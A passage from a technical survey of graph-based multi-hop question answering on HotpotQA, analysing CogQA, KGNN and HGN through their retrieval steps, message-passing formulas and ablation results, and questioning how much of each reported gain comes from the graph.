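For comparison questions, CogQA instead subtracts one entity's vector from the other's and passes the difference to one of two further classifiers. One chooses between the entities, and the other answers yes or no.

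In the real system, the vectors start out less neatly separated. BERT reads the article on *Old School* along with the question and the clue, the sentence about the diner. Its self-attention can therefore connect the two facts before any message passing, which is part of what the graph network is meant to do.

The graph network doesn't affect which articles CogQA reads, either. Ding and colleagues updated the vectors after the graph was complete, because this was more efficient than updating them during the loop and made no apparent difference to performance. While CogQA is reading, only the clue sentences pass from one article to the next, copied word for word. The graph network then ranks the candidates that the loop has found.

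### Why a single search misses the second article

Yang and colleagues' HotpotQA baseline searches Wikipedia once, using the question as its query. It ranks up to 5,000 paragraphs by the word pairs they share with the question, giving rare pairs more weight, and passes the top ten to the reading model. On the development set, those ten included only 56% of the relevant paragraphs, and the average rank of a relevant paragraph was 315.

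One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The woman is Shirley Temple, but the question doesn't name her, and its wording is mostly about the film. Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Simple yet Effective Bridge Reasoning for Open-Domain Multi-Hop Question Answering*, found that her article never appears among the baseline's top results. Retrieving more paragraphs is inefficient, because there is no reason for an article that shares no distinctive words with the question to rank above thousands of others. The article on the film does match the question, and it names her. Once BERT has extracted her name, CogQA can fetch her article by its title.

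In *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019), Qi, Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of a second search. Their system, GoldEn Retriever, takes a phrase from the first results and uses it as the next query. A single search with a standard search engine found both relevant paragraphs for 36.9% of development questions. Two searches, also returning ten paragraphs in total, found both for 61.0%. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019), which introduced a later retriever, reports a similar figure for CogQA, 57.8%.

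Mavi and colleagues note that HotpotQA's bridge questions are an especially favourable test for CogQA because they were built from linked articles. If a question's second fact appeared in an article about something else, CogQA would have no title to look up.

### Where the gain comes from

On 4 March 2019, CogQA led the fullwiki leaderboard with a joint F1 of 34.9 on the test set, against 23.6 for the best rival. The abstract of the version that Ding and colleagues published that July gives the rival's score as 23.1. A pipeline of BERT models submitted on 15 May overtook it with 47.6, according to Qi and colleagues, and *Transformer-XH* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reached 51.3.

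Ding and colleagues' ablations on the development set show what each part contributed:

| Version | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline | 32.9 | 40.9 | 17.2 |
| Baseline with CogQA's starting entities added | 34.0 | 49.3 | 21.1 |
| CogQA starting only from retrieved paragraphs | 46.2 | 48.2 | 29.9 |
| CogQA starting only from entities in the question | 40.4 | 49.9 | 30.1 |
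| CogQA without the graph network | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.5 |
| Full CogQA | 49.4 | 58.5 | 35.3 |

The full system scores 18.1 points of joint F1 above the baseline, and it keeps 15.3 of those points when the graph network is removed. Not all of the 15.3 comes from iterative reading, because this version also has BERT and better starting entities. But the starting entities add only 3.9 points to the baseline, and a plain BERT reader reached a joint F1 of 17.8, barely above the baseline, which doesn't use BERT. Most of the gain therefore seems to require iterative reading, with BERT as a reader accurate enough to make it work.

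Ding and colleagues gave more credit to the graph network, pointing out that without it, CogQA's lead over the best competitor on answer scores falls by about half. The graph network accounts for a smaller share of the gain over the baseline. Answer F1 rises by 12.1 points without it and by another 4.4 with it.

The 4.4-point difference is too large to be explained by the sampling of questions, but message passing may not account for all of it. The version without the graph network returns the span BERT gave the highest probability. BERT assigned these probabilities one article at a time, so they may not be comparable between articles. The full version adds a predictor trained to compare candidates from the whole graph. A test that kept this predictor and deleted only the edges would have separated the two effects, but Ding and colleagues did not report one.

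An outside comparison also suggests that the graph network is less important than finding the right article. Xiong and colleagues built a "bridge reasoner" with neither BERT nor a graph network. It reads the first set of retrieved paragraphs, ranks the hyperlinks in them and passes the ten most promising linked articles to a reader. Starting from the same paragraphs, it and CogQA both scored an answer F1 of 46.2, even though CogQA uses BERT in several places and the bridge reasoner was paired with a much weaker reader.

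Zhao and colleagues instead reimplemented CogQA and gave it better starting paragraphs, ranked by a BERT model. Joint F1 on the development set rose from 35.3 to 43.4. This gain of 8.1 points is almost three times the 2.8 points the graph network adds, although the reimplementation may differ from the original in other ways.

### Comparison questions did not improve

Ding and colleagues reported no improvement over the baseline on "alternative" questions, which ask for a choice between two entities, or on "general" questions, which have yes-or-no answers. They attributed this to a lack of supervision, because the marked supporting facts don't show how to get from two facts to a judgement about them. They thought more human labelling would be needed.

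Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of the development set fits this. The baseline figures are from Yang and colleagues:

| Answer F1 | Bridge questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline | 30.4 | 50.7 |
| CogQA | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| CogQA with better starting paragraphs | 56.9 | 60.9 |

Almost all of CogQA's gain is on bridge questions. Comparison questions usually have no hidden name to discover, so they test System 2 better than they test the loop. A graph network that reasoned well over the facts it was given should have helped with them. But better starting paragraphs raise the comparison score by nearly ten points, as the last row shows, so retrieval was also part of the problem.

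### The "logical rigor" ratio

To check that CogQA was not just matching patterns, Ding and colleagues measured the share of exactly correct answers for which the system also returned exactly the right supporting facts (joint EM divided by answer EM). They called this logical rigor and reported 33.4% for CogQA on the test set, against 7.9% for the baseline and 30.3% for QFE, which extracts supporting sentences one after another.

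Their own development scores make it hard to read the ratio as a measure of reasoning:

| Version of CogQA | Answer EM | Joint EM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting only from entities in the question | 30.7 | 12.4 | 40.4% |
| Without the graph network | 33.6 | 12.3 | 36.6% |
| Full | 37.6 | 12.2 | 32.4% |
| Starting only from retrieved paragraphs | 34.6 | 8.3 | 24.0% |

Adding the graph network lowers the ratio from 36.6% to 32.4%. It produces about 300 more correct answers among the 7,405 questions, but no more answers with a complete and exact set of evidence. If System 2 supplied the logical rigor, adding it should have raised the ratio. The version with the highest ratio also gives the fewest correct answers of the four.

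The ratio mostly reflects how well a system finds and selects supporting sentences. If a system's evidence were unrelated to its answers, the ratio would equal its supporting-fact EM, which on the test set is 22.8% for CogQA and 14.2% for QFE. Measured against these baselines, QFE's answers and evidence are more closely linked than CogQA's, despite QFE's lower ratio. GoldEn Retriever, which uses neither BERT nor a graph network, has a ratio of 47.6%. The ratio also shares a weakness with joint F1, because a system can use keywords to find each supporting sentence separately.

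### What the saved graph explains

CogQA's graph is better evidence about its own process than DFGN's highest-scoring paths. DFGN has all the selected text in front of it, and a path is one of many routes that information could have taken. If CogQA reaches an article that was not in its starting set, it must have extracted the title from an article it read earlier, and the edge records which one. *Enhancing Agentic Textual Graph Retrieval with Synthetic Stepwise Supervision* (2025) describes a language-model agent that keeps a similar log of the entities it explores and the relations it chooses. The record is less informative about the final choice of answer, which depends on vectors that a person can't read. (A later section covers a test by Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) in which CogQA answered each hop separately.)

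The saved graph can also help a person judge an apparent mistake. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, CogQA answered "Marijus Adomaitis" where the reference answer was "Ten Walls", and scored zero. The graph shows that CogQA had reached the Ten Walls article and extracted the musician's real name from it.

That question describes the musician without naming any entity, so the version of CogQA that starts only from the question has no entity to start from. The full system found its starting point through ordinary keyword search. Qi and colleagues argued that a system centred on entity names, such as CogQA, may miss purely descriptive clues. GoldEn Retriever can use any phrase as a query, including "Corliss Archer in the film Kiss and Tell". It scored about the same as CogQA on answers in the fullwiki test (48.6 against 48.9 F1) with a weaker reader, and over six points higher on supporting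 facts.

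## KGNN: edges taken from a knowledge base

An edge in DFGN or CogQA shows that two names occur together, or that one article mentions the subject of another, but not how the two are related. KGNN (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2019, *Multi-Paragraph Reasoning with Knowledge-enhanced Graph Neural Network*) adds some edges that specify the relation. It takes them from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples such as ("Wildest Dreams", lyrics by, Max Martin).

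The KGNN paper argued that earlier systems either read every paragraph separately and couldn't combine facts, or joined all the paragraphs into one long text, which takes a lot of time and memory. KGNN also reads the paragraphs separately, but uses a graph to connect them. Unlike DFGN's encoder, KGNN's can't relate one paragraph to another, so KGNN depends more on its graph.

### Same-entity edges and five relations

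The spaCy toolkit finds the names in each paragraph and links them to Wikidata entries. All mentions of an entity within one paragraph share a node, and two rules supply the edges:

- A same-entity edge joins nodes in different paragraphs that stand for the same entity.
- A relation edge joins two entities if Wikidata lists one of five relations between them: director, position held, record label, lyrics by, or adapted from.

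Linking names to Wikidata could fix a weakness in DFGN, whose links between paragraphs require identical spelling. "Swift" and "Taylor Swift" can lead to the same entry if the toolkit picks the right one. However, KGNN has no edges between names whose only connection is appearing in the same sentence.

Ye and colleagues chose the five relations because they are common in question answering, but the list is short for HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues had avoided writing HotpotQA's questions from a knowledge base because a fixed set of relations limits the range of questions. The Schmeichel question requires relations for father and award, and neither is on the list. The list partly covers the question about the actress in *Kiss and Tell*, since "position held" matches its second hop. No listed relation connects a film to its cast, but a same-entity edge can link the two articles if both name Shirley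 Temple. Ye and colleagues didn't report how many questions had even one relation edge.

Newer systems don't depend on such a short list. *Cognition on Graph* (2026) uses all of Wikidata and alternates between it and Wikipedia's text, because either source alone may be incomplete. *Wikontic* (2025) uses language models to build a graph from the text itself, with Wikidata's entity and relation types. Its tests include HotpotQA.

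### Weights that depend on the question

KGNN's encoder has a character-level layer, self-attention and bi-attention, like the HotpotQA baseline. None of these is a pre-trained Transformer, the type of network to which BERT belongs. To make a node's vector, KGNN averages the word vectors in each mention of the entity and then takes the largest value in each position across the mentions. One step of message passing is:

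$$v_i'=\sum_r\frac{\alpha_r}{|N_r(i)|}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)}\phi_r(v_j)$$

$$\phi_r(v_j)=\text{FFN}(v_j+E_r),\qquad \alpha=\text{softmax}\left(\text{FFN}(\bar Q)\right)$$

Here $N_r(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours along edges of type $r$, and FFN is a small feed-forward network. The function $\phi_r$ adds a learned vector $E_r$ to the neighbour's vector, so the same neighbour sends a different message along a "director" edge than along a "record label" edge. KGNN averages the messages of each type and multiplies the average by a weight $\alpha_r$.

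The softmax makes these weights add to 1. They come from $\bar Q$, a vector for the whole question, so a question about who wrote a song should give "lyrics by" a high weight. Unlike the weights in standard graph attention, KGNN's don't depend on the two nodes that an edge joins, so all of a song's writers count equally.

The results then have to return to the text. Let $p$ be the current vector of a word and $u$ the new vector of the entity it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. A reset gate $g$ mixes them:

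$$g=\text{sigmoid}(W_pp+W_uu),\qquad \hat u=g*u+(1-g)*p$$

The matrices $W_p$ and $W_u$ are learned, and the asterisk denotes position-by-position multiplication. Where $g$ is 0.7, the mixture gives the graph value a weight of 0.7 and the text value a weight of 0.3. A self-attention layer spreads the mixed vectors through the paragraph, and KGNN adds the output to the original word vectors. It then builds new node vectors from the updated text and repeats the process. Finally, it scores possible answers in every paragraph on a common scale.

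### "Wildest Dreams"

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who co-wrote the Taylor Swift song whose video premiered during the pre-show of the 2015 MTV Video Music Awards. According to one paragraph, the video for "Wildest Dreams" premiered there. According to the other, Swift wrote the song with its producers, Max Martin and Shellback, and Big Machine Records released it to radio. A same-entity edge joins the two nodes for the song. "Lyrics by" edges connect the song to Martin and Shellback, and a "record label" edge connects it to Big Machine Records.

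Suppose the weights computed from the question are 0.5 for same-entity edges, 0.4 for "lyrics by" and 0.05 for "record label", with the other three relations sharing the rest. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the learned functions leave vectors unchanged.) The song's node in the first paragraph starts with 1 unit of information about the pre-show. In step one, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 reaches the song's node in the second paragraph. In step two, the nodes for Martin and Shellback each receive 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while the record company's node receives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The gate attaches this information to the words "Max Martin" and "Shellback", and the predictor can mark the whole phrase, including the "and" between them.

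The route needs a same-entity edge first and a "lyrics by" edge second, but the published formulas give both types the same weights at each step. KGNN therefore can't use the question to favour one type at one step and the other at the next, though it may not need to. Read literally, the edge rule joins any two nodes whose entities have a listed relation, even in different paragraphs. That would connect the song in the first paragraph directly to its writers, so one step would be enough.

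The example also has a shortcut, since "Taylor Swift", "song" and "co-wrote" all match the sentence that contains the answer. The Wikidata triple behind the relation edge already records who wrote the lyrics, so the graph can point to Martin even if KGNN misreads the sentence about him. This could make answers more accurate, but part of the improvement would come from looking up a fact rather than reasoning over the two paragraphs.

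### What retraining does to the baseline

On the test sets, KGNN is well ahead of the published baseline:

| Setting and system | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor, baseline | 59.02 | 64.49 | 40.16 |
| Distractor, KGNN | 65.75 | 76.79 | 52.82 |
| Fullwiki, baseline | 32.89 | 37.71 | 16.15 |
| Fullwiki, KGNN | 37.19 | 47.19 | 24.66 |

Ye and colleagues cite KGNN's 12.66-point lead in the distractor setting as evidence that the model is effective. But they report in a footnote that training the baseline's official code with Adam raised its joint F1 by about ten points. The retrained baseline scores 50.72 in their comparison of different numbers of layers, evidently on the development set, and KGNN scores 54.05. KGNN's gain over an equally well-trained baseline is therefore about 3.3 points.

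Nishida, Nishida and colleagues (2019) reimplemented this baseline in *Answering while Summarizing*, the paper that introduced QFE, and raised its score to 54.9. Their main change was to increase the size of its hidden vectors from 50 to 150.

| System, development set | Joint EM | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as Yang and colleagues published it | 11.56 | 40.86 |
| Baseline reading each paragraph separately | 11.87 | 41.87 |
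| Baseline retrained by Ye and colleagues | 18.14 | 50.72 |
| KGNN, one layer | 22.26 | 53.50 |
| KGNN, two layers | 22.41 | 54.05 |
| KGNN, three layers | 22.24 | 53.49 |
| Larger baseline of Nishida and colleagues | 21.9 | 54.9 |

The baseline's joint F1 ranges from 40.86 to 54.9 depending on its size and training, a spread four times as large as KGNN's gain. The last row shows that a lead over the published baseline is very weak evidence that graphs help. KGNN's graph may still be useful, since KGNN might also improve with larger vectors. QFE, which uses neither a graph nor BERT, entered the HotpotQA distractor leaderboard six months before KGNN did in May 2019, and its joint F1 was almost seven points higher than KGNN's.

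The graph looks most useful when KGNN is compared with a version that reads each paragraph separately. Like KGNN, this version encodes the paragraphs one by one and scores answers on a common scale, but it doesn't connect the paragraphs between those two steps. KGNN beats it by 12.2 points, so connecting the paragraphs clearly matters. However, the ordinary baseline connects them by joining them into one text, and this recovers 8.9 of the 12.2 points. For ten paragraphs, this simpler method therefore provides most of the graph's benefit.

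The remaining 3.3-point gain is too large to be explained by which questions were sampled, but it may not all come from the edges. Each KGNN layer includes its own self-attention, which could help without any graph. The gain may also depend on the encoder, since graphs seem to help most when the encoder isn't fine-tuned for the task, as discussed in a later section.

KGNN performs best with two layers, which Ye and colleagues explained by noting that most HotpotQA questions need two hops. The differences are too small to support this explanation. The second layer adds 0.55 points and the third removes 0.56, which could easily be chance. One layer already provides 2.8 of the 3.3 points gained with two.

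### "Robust" to more paragraphs

Ye and colleagues also describe KGNN as robust, by which they mean that it copes with more text. In the fullwiki setting, they gave both systems 10, 20 or 30 retrieved paragraphs per question and measured joint F1:

| Paragraphs | Baseline | KGNN | KGNN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.77 | 22.20 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 20.88 | 25.02 | 4.14 |
| 30 | 21.52 | 25.12 | 3.60 |

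Scores rise with more paragraphs because a longer list is more likely to include the relevant ones. KGNN makes better use of the longer list, gaining 2.9 points compared with the baseline's 0.75. This may be because of the graph, or because KGNN reads paragraphs separately instead of processing 30 of them as one sequence. Testing the version of the baseline that also reads them separately could have shown which, but Ye and colleagues reported no score for it here.

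This tests tolerance for extra text. It is not an adversarial test, because a search program supplied the additional paragraphs and nobody wrote them to mislead. Researchers have attacked DFGN with misleading text, but apparently nobody has published an attack on KGNN.

KGNN's fullwiki score is also about ten points below that of CogQA, which can fetch further articles as it reads. KGNN applies its graph only to paragraphs that a search has already found.

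### What do the relation edges add?

Ye and colleagues didn't report an ablation that removes the Wikidata relation edges, keeps the same-entity edges and retrains the model, which would measure the value of the relations. All their comparisons change the whole model, the number of layers or the number of paragraphs, so the 3.3 points could come entirely from same-entity edges, which don't need Wikidata's relations.

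Other systems give some idea of what to expect. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Guided Text Retrieval and Reading for Open Domain Question Answering*, connected whole passages through Wikidata relations and read them with BERT. They also used the relations to find passages, starting from an initial search and moving on to articles about related entities. Their scores are EM on the test sets of three collections of questions, which people had not written specifically to require several hops:

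| Search and reader | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search, no graph in the reader | 20.8 | 28.7 | 54.0 |
| Wikidata-guided search, no graph in the reader | 31.8 | 33.5 | 55.0 |
| Wikidata-guided search, unlabelled edges | 36.4 | 34.1 | 54.2 |
| Wikidata-guided search, labelled edges | 36.0 | 34.5 | 56.0 |

Labelling the edges with their relations changes the score by −0.4, +0.4 and +1.8 points. The versions with and without labels also average their messages differently, so even these differences may not be due to the labels. On WebQuestions and Natural Questions, the knowledge base helped much more with finding passages than with reading them, but KGNN didn't use it to find passages. The gain of 11 points on WebQuestions is partly due to the dataset, whose creators designed the questions to be answered from another knowledge base, Freebase.

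*Grape* (Ju, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which adds Wikidata relations between the names in a question and those in a passage, provides better evidence that stored facts help. It improved EM by up to 2.2 points on the same three collections, and the improvement nearly doubled on questions for which the knowledge base could supply a relevant fact. There would be little reason to expect that difference if the gain came only from the extra layers. But such questions made up only 20% of Natural Questions, 33% of TriviaQA and 58% of WebQuestions, even with every type of relation counted, and KGNN's five relations would cover fewer.

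*Explicit Graph Reasoning Fusing Knowledge and Contextual Information for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest test on HotpotQA. Its system, KIFGraph, extracts triples such as (*Carol*, directed by, Todd Haynes) from the paragraphs themselves and draws an unlabelled edge between the two names in each triple. Adding these edges to HGN's graph, with RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) as the encoder, raised answer F1 from 82.22 to 82.44 and joint F1 from 74.37 to 74.41, but lowered supporting-fact F1 from 88.58 to 88.29. Deng and colleagues considered the edges effective, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

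They reported a much larger gain for DFGN, from 59.89 to 66.41 joint F1, when they gave it their full graph. That graph also has sentence and paragraph nodes, which DFGN lacks and KIFGraph adopted from HGN, so the new relation edges may account for little of the gain.

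## HGN: paragraphs, sentences and entities in one graph

HGN's graph has nodes for the question, paragraphs, sentences and names. In *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued that graphs built mainly from names can help predict answers but are not enough for finding supporting facts, which are sentences. HGN can label the supporting facts directly because each sentence has its own node. Fang and colleagues published a revised version in November 2020, with a changed model and higher scores.

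The main example in the HGN paper is the question of where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. According to one paragraph, Adriana Trigiani wrote and directed the film. According to another, she is based in Greenwich Village, New York City, which is the answer.

### Following hyperlinks to the second paragraph

To select paragraphs, HGN first looks for ones whose titles match the question. If there are none, it looks for paragraphs containing a name from the question, and if that fails, it takes the paragraph that a ranking model scores highest. The ranking model reads the question with one paragraph at a time, like DFGN's selector. HGN then follows the Wikipedia hyperlinks in these first paragraphs to find paragraphs for the second hop. In the example, the film's title matches the question, and the sentence naming its director links to her article. Two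 more paragraphs with high ranking scores bring the total to four.

Fang and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on the development set, using a BERT-base ranking model:

| Selection method | Paragraphs kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above a threshold, as in DFGN | 3.26 | 60.28 | 98.27 |
| Two highest-ranked | 2 | 93.43 | 93.43 |
| HGN, first step only | 1.24 | 96.10 | 59.74 |
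| HGN, two paragraphs | 2 | 94.53 | 94.53 |
| Four highest-ranked | 4 | 49.39 | 98.48 |
| HGN, four paragraphs | 4 | 49.45 | 98.74 |

Following hyperlinks improves recall by 1.1 points with two paragraphs, but by only 0.26 points with the four that HGN uses. The ranking model usually finds paragraphs like the one on Trigiani without using the name given in the first paragraph. Like CogQA, HGN benefits from HotpotQA's reliance on linked articles. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2021) object in *Graph-free Multi-hop Reading Comprehension* that relying on Wikipedia's links makes the method hard to use on other text.

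### Four types of node and seven types of edge

The graph has one question node and up to 4 paragraph nodes, 40 sentence nodes and 60 entity nodes. The spaCy toolkit finds the entities. Seven types of edge connect the nodes, all of them usable in both directions:

| Edge between | In the example |
|---|---|
| The question and a paragraph | The question and the film's paragraph |
| The question and an entity it names | The question and "Big Stone Gap" |
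| A paragraph and a sentence in it | Trigiani's paragraph and the sentence about where she is based |
| A sentence and a paragraph it links to | The sentence naming the director and Trigiani's paragraph |
| A sentence and an entity in it | The sentence about where she is based and "Greenwich Village" |
| Two paragraphs | The film's paragraph and Trigiani's |
| Two neighbouring sentences in a paragraph | The first and second sentences about the film |

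To give the nodes their starting vectors, HGN passes the question and all the selected paragraphs through the encoder as one sequence. The main version uses RoBERTa-large. A bi-attention layer and a BiLSTM follow. A BiLSTM is a pair of recurrent networks, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards. The vector for a sentence combines two of their outputs:

$$s_i=\text{MLP}\left([\overleftarrow{M}_{\text{start}(i)}\,\|\,\overrightarrow{M}_{\text{end}(i)}]\right)$$

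Here $M$ is the BiLSTM's output and MLP is a small feed-forward network. Paragraph and entity vectors come from the same formula with separate MLPs. The BiLSTM's forward network has processed the whole sentence by the last token, and its backward network has done so by the first. Both have also processed text outside the sentence, and RoBERTa has already related the paragraphs to one another, so a node can hold information about its surroundings before any message passing.

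Graph attention then updates the nodes. The main change from the standard version is that each type of edge has its own learned weights $w_{e}$, so the weight that node $i$ gives to its neighbour $j$ is:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(\text{LeakyReLU}(w_{e_{ij}}^{\top}[h_i\,\|\,h_j])\right)}{\sum_{k\in N_i}\exp\left(\text{LeakyReLU}(w_{e_{ik}}^{\top}[h_i\,\|\,h_k])\right)}$$

HGN can therefore learn to treat a hyperlink differently from an edge between neighbouring sentences. Suppose Trigiani's paragraph has four neighbours, and the hyperlink edge to the sentence naming the director scores 2 while the other three edges score 0. That sentence then gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+3)=0.71$, and the other neighbours get about 0.10 each. Unlike KGNN's weights, which depend only on the question and the type of edge, HGN's also depend on the two nodes.

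### One round is too short for the route

*Graph Attention with Hierarchies for Multi-hop Question Answering* (He, Gorinski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original HGN has only one layer of graph attention, so each message travels along one edge. Fang and colleagues, however, describe HGN as reasoning over several hops by traversing the graph's edges. The sentence naming the director is two edges from the sentence about Greenwich Village, with Trigiani's paragraph between them. In one round, the first sentence can update the paragraph node, but the second sentence receives only the vector the paragraph had before that update.

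The graph attention layer therefore can't carry the director's identity along the route to the sentence containing the answer. If HGN connects the two facts, either the encoder must partly connect them before the graph is used, or the answer predictor must do so afterwards.

Once HGN has selected the right paragraphs, the example doesn't require the connection. Wu and colleagues use the same question to illustrate a reasoning shortcut, because "New York city" in the question closely matches "Greenwich Village, New York City" in the text. But they add that finding Trigiani's paragraph requires the paragraph about the film. In this example, the hop happens during paragraph selection, and the reader only needs to match keywords.

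### Why the answer does not come from an entity node

HGN predicts supporting facts from the sentence nodes but takes its answer from the text. Many answers are not names, and even a place name may not correspond to a single node. If spaCy splits "Greenwich Village, New York City" into two entities, neither node contains the full reference answer.

The revised version uses a gate to bring information from the graph back to the text:

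$$\bar H=\text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}(MW_m)\,\text{ReLU}(H'W_m')^{\top}\right)H'$$

$$G=\text{sigmoid}\left([M\,\|\,\bar H]W_s\right)*\tanh\left([M\,\|\,\bar H]W_t\right)$$

$H'$ contains the updated node vectors, and the matrices $W$ are learned. The first formula compares each word with every node and gives the word a weighted average of the node vectors. The second combines that average with the word's own vector, and the sigmoid controls how much of each number passes through. The comparison ignores the edges, so a word in one paragraph can use information from a sentence node in another even if no edge joins them. The gate can therefore connect facts in a way that is closer to self-attention than to following a path through the graph.

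Training combines errors from several predictions:

$$L=L_{\text{start}}+L_{\text{end}}+L_{\text{para}}+5L_{\text{sent}}+L_{\text{entity}}+L_{\text{type}}$$

The first two terms cover the start and end of the answer. The others cover the relevant paragraphs, the supporting sentences, the entity that matches the answer, and the answer type. For the entity term, HGN selects one of the entity nodes or "none of these". It does not use this choice when answering questions, so the term serves only as regularisation, an additional training target meant to produce more useful vectors.

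The effect is small. In the first version, removing the entity term lowered joint F1 from 73.01 to 72.87, and removing the paragraph term as well lowered it to 72.70. Either change could be due to chance.

### Test results

| Setting | Date | Encoder | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | September 2019 | BERT, whole-word masking | 79.36 | 87.33 | 71.03 |
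| Distractor | December 2019 | RoBERTa-large | 82.19 | 88.47 | 74.21 |
| Fullwiki | October 2019 | RoBERTa-large | 69.16 | 76.39 | 59.86 |
| Fullwiki | February 2020 | ALBERT | 71.41 | 77.37 | 62.26 |

HGN led both leaderboards when Fang and colleagues first submitted it. In the fullwiki setting, it used paragraphs found by the BERT pipeline that had overtaken CogQA in May 2019. That pipeline scored 47.60 with its own reader and 12 points more with HGN as the reader. HGN had a stronger encoder as well as a graph, so the leaderboard scores don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

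Longformer and ETC, two long-input encoders used without a graph, came within about a point of HGN's distractor score in 2020. Wu and colleagues' S2G, which also uses no graph, passed it in 2021 with 75.45. On a version of the HotpotQA leaderboard with entries up to June 2024, HGN's best entries rank 17th in the distractor setting and 30th in fullwiki. Beam Retrieval, the distractor leader, reached an answer F1 of 85.04 and a supporting-fact F1 of 90.09 in *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2023).

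### Adding the graph step by step

Fang and colleagues tested the graph's contribution by adding its parts in stages, with RoBERTa-large as the encoder. The first version and the revised one report these joint F1 scores on the development set:

| Graph | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.02 | 71.02 |
| Paragraphs and sentences | 72.61 | 73.83 |
| Entities added | 72.79 | 74.13 |
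| All edges | 73.01 | 74.37 |

Most of the gain comes from the paragraph and sentence nodes. Entity nodes, from which DFGN and KGNN build their whole graphs, add only 0.18 points in the first version and 0.30 in the revised one. Fang and colleagues suggested that entities may bring in noise as well as useful information.

The total gain from the graph is 3.35 points in the revised version, but the comparison may be unfair. Every score with a graph rose by more than a point between versions, while the graph-free model's score, answer F1 (80.58) and supporting-fact F1 (85.83) all stayed the same. Fang and colleagues had added the gate and replaced the BERT-base ranking model with RoBERTa-large, apparently without retraining the graph-free model. If so, some of the 3.35 points may come from better paragraph selection or training, and the first version's gain of 1.99 is the safer estimate. Shao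 and colleagues' graph-free RoBERTa-large reader scored 73.78, nearly three points above HGN's graph-free model. A later section examines why their ablation of DFGN gave such a different result.

The graph improves supporting-fact prediction more than answer prediction. In the revised version, supporting-fact F1 rises by 2.75 points, from 85.83 to 88.58, and answer F1 by 1.64, from 80.58 to 82.22. In the first version, which had no gate and passed the graph's output to the answer predictor only as sentence scores, the gains were 2.10 and 0.42. The larger gain for supporting facts fits the design, since HGN labels them from the sentence nodes and gives their errors five times the weight of the other loss terms.

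In one published example, the question is what the driver who came second in the 1962 German Grand Prix founded. Without a graph, the model returned the sentence about John Surtees finishing second but missed the one about him founding the Surtees Racing Organisation. HGN returned both. Fang and colleagues credited the edges that join the first sentence to Surtees's paragraph and that paragraph to the second sentence. That route is again two edges long, so a single round can't carry information from the first sentence to the second. The improvement may instead have come from having an updated node for each sentence.

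### Encoders and the comparison with DFGN

Changing the encoder raises joint F1 much more than adding the graph does. In the first version, joint F1 rises from 66.01 with BERT-base to 71.45 with a larger BERT trained by masking whole words, and to 73.01 with RoBERTa-large. In the revised version, moving from BERT-base to the still stronger ALBERT adds about 9 points. The trained models on GitHub's *HGN* code page score 74.36 with RoBERTa-large and 75.74 with ALBERT.

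To separate HGN's design from its encoder, Fang and colleagues compared it with DFGN using BERT-base for both. HGN scored 66.01 and DFGN 59.89, and they concluded that the gain came from better model design. But the two systems had not trained BERT in the same way. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned it, while they note in an appendix that the original DFGN did not. (The learning rates fit this account: Xiao and colleagues used 0.0001, ten times the rate in HGN's final settings and more typical of training new layers on a frozen encoder.)

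Fang and colleagues supplied a fairer comparison themselves by changing DFGN's code to fine-tune BERT and giving it HGN's paragraphs:

| Reader, all with BERT-base | Encoder | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN as published | Frozen | 59.89 |
| DFGN with threshold selection | Fine-tuned | 63.04 |
| DFGN with HGN's two paragraphs | Fine-tuned | 63.87 |
| DFGN with HGN's four paragraphs | Fine-tuned | 63.63 |
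| No graph, HGN's two paragraphs | Fine-tuned | 63.94 |
| No graph, HGN's four paragraphs | Fine-tuned | 64.24 |
| HGN, first version | Fine-tuned | 66.01 |

Fine-tuning accounts for roughly half of HGN's 6.12-point lead over the published DFGN. Plain BERT-base, given HGN's four paragraphs and no graph, beats the published DFGN by 4.35 points and trails HGN by 1.77. The 1.77-point gap is close to the 1.99 points that the graph added to RoBERTa-large in the first version, so HGN's graph probably helps a fine-tuned encoder a little. DFGN's graph doesn't appear to help, since fine-tuned DFGN scores slightly below plain BERT-base with the same paragraphs.

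Even HGN's remaining gain can't be attributed to the edges alone. The graph network adds 29 million parameters to RoBERTa's 355 million, along with predictions from paragraph, sentence and entity nodes. Fang and colleagues did not report testing a version with the same nodes and layers but randomly placed edges, which would have shown whether it matters which nodes are connected.

### One hundred errors

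Fang and colleagues also sorted 100 of HGN's wrong answers by hand:

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple possible answers | 24 | "third season" where the reference is "three" |
| Single-passage reading | 20 | The wrong sports team for the brothers Case and Colt McCoy |
| Multi-hop | 16 | The wrong college team for a Philadelphia 76ers point guard |
| Common sense or outside knowledge | 16 | "Ghanaian" where the reference is "Ghana" |
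| Counting and comparing | 15 | The wrong answer to which of two quarterbacks was born first |
| Faulty annotation | 9 | "Hamburger SV" for a Hamburg sports club, where the reference is a player's name |

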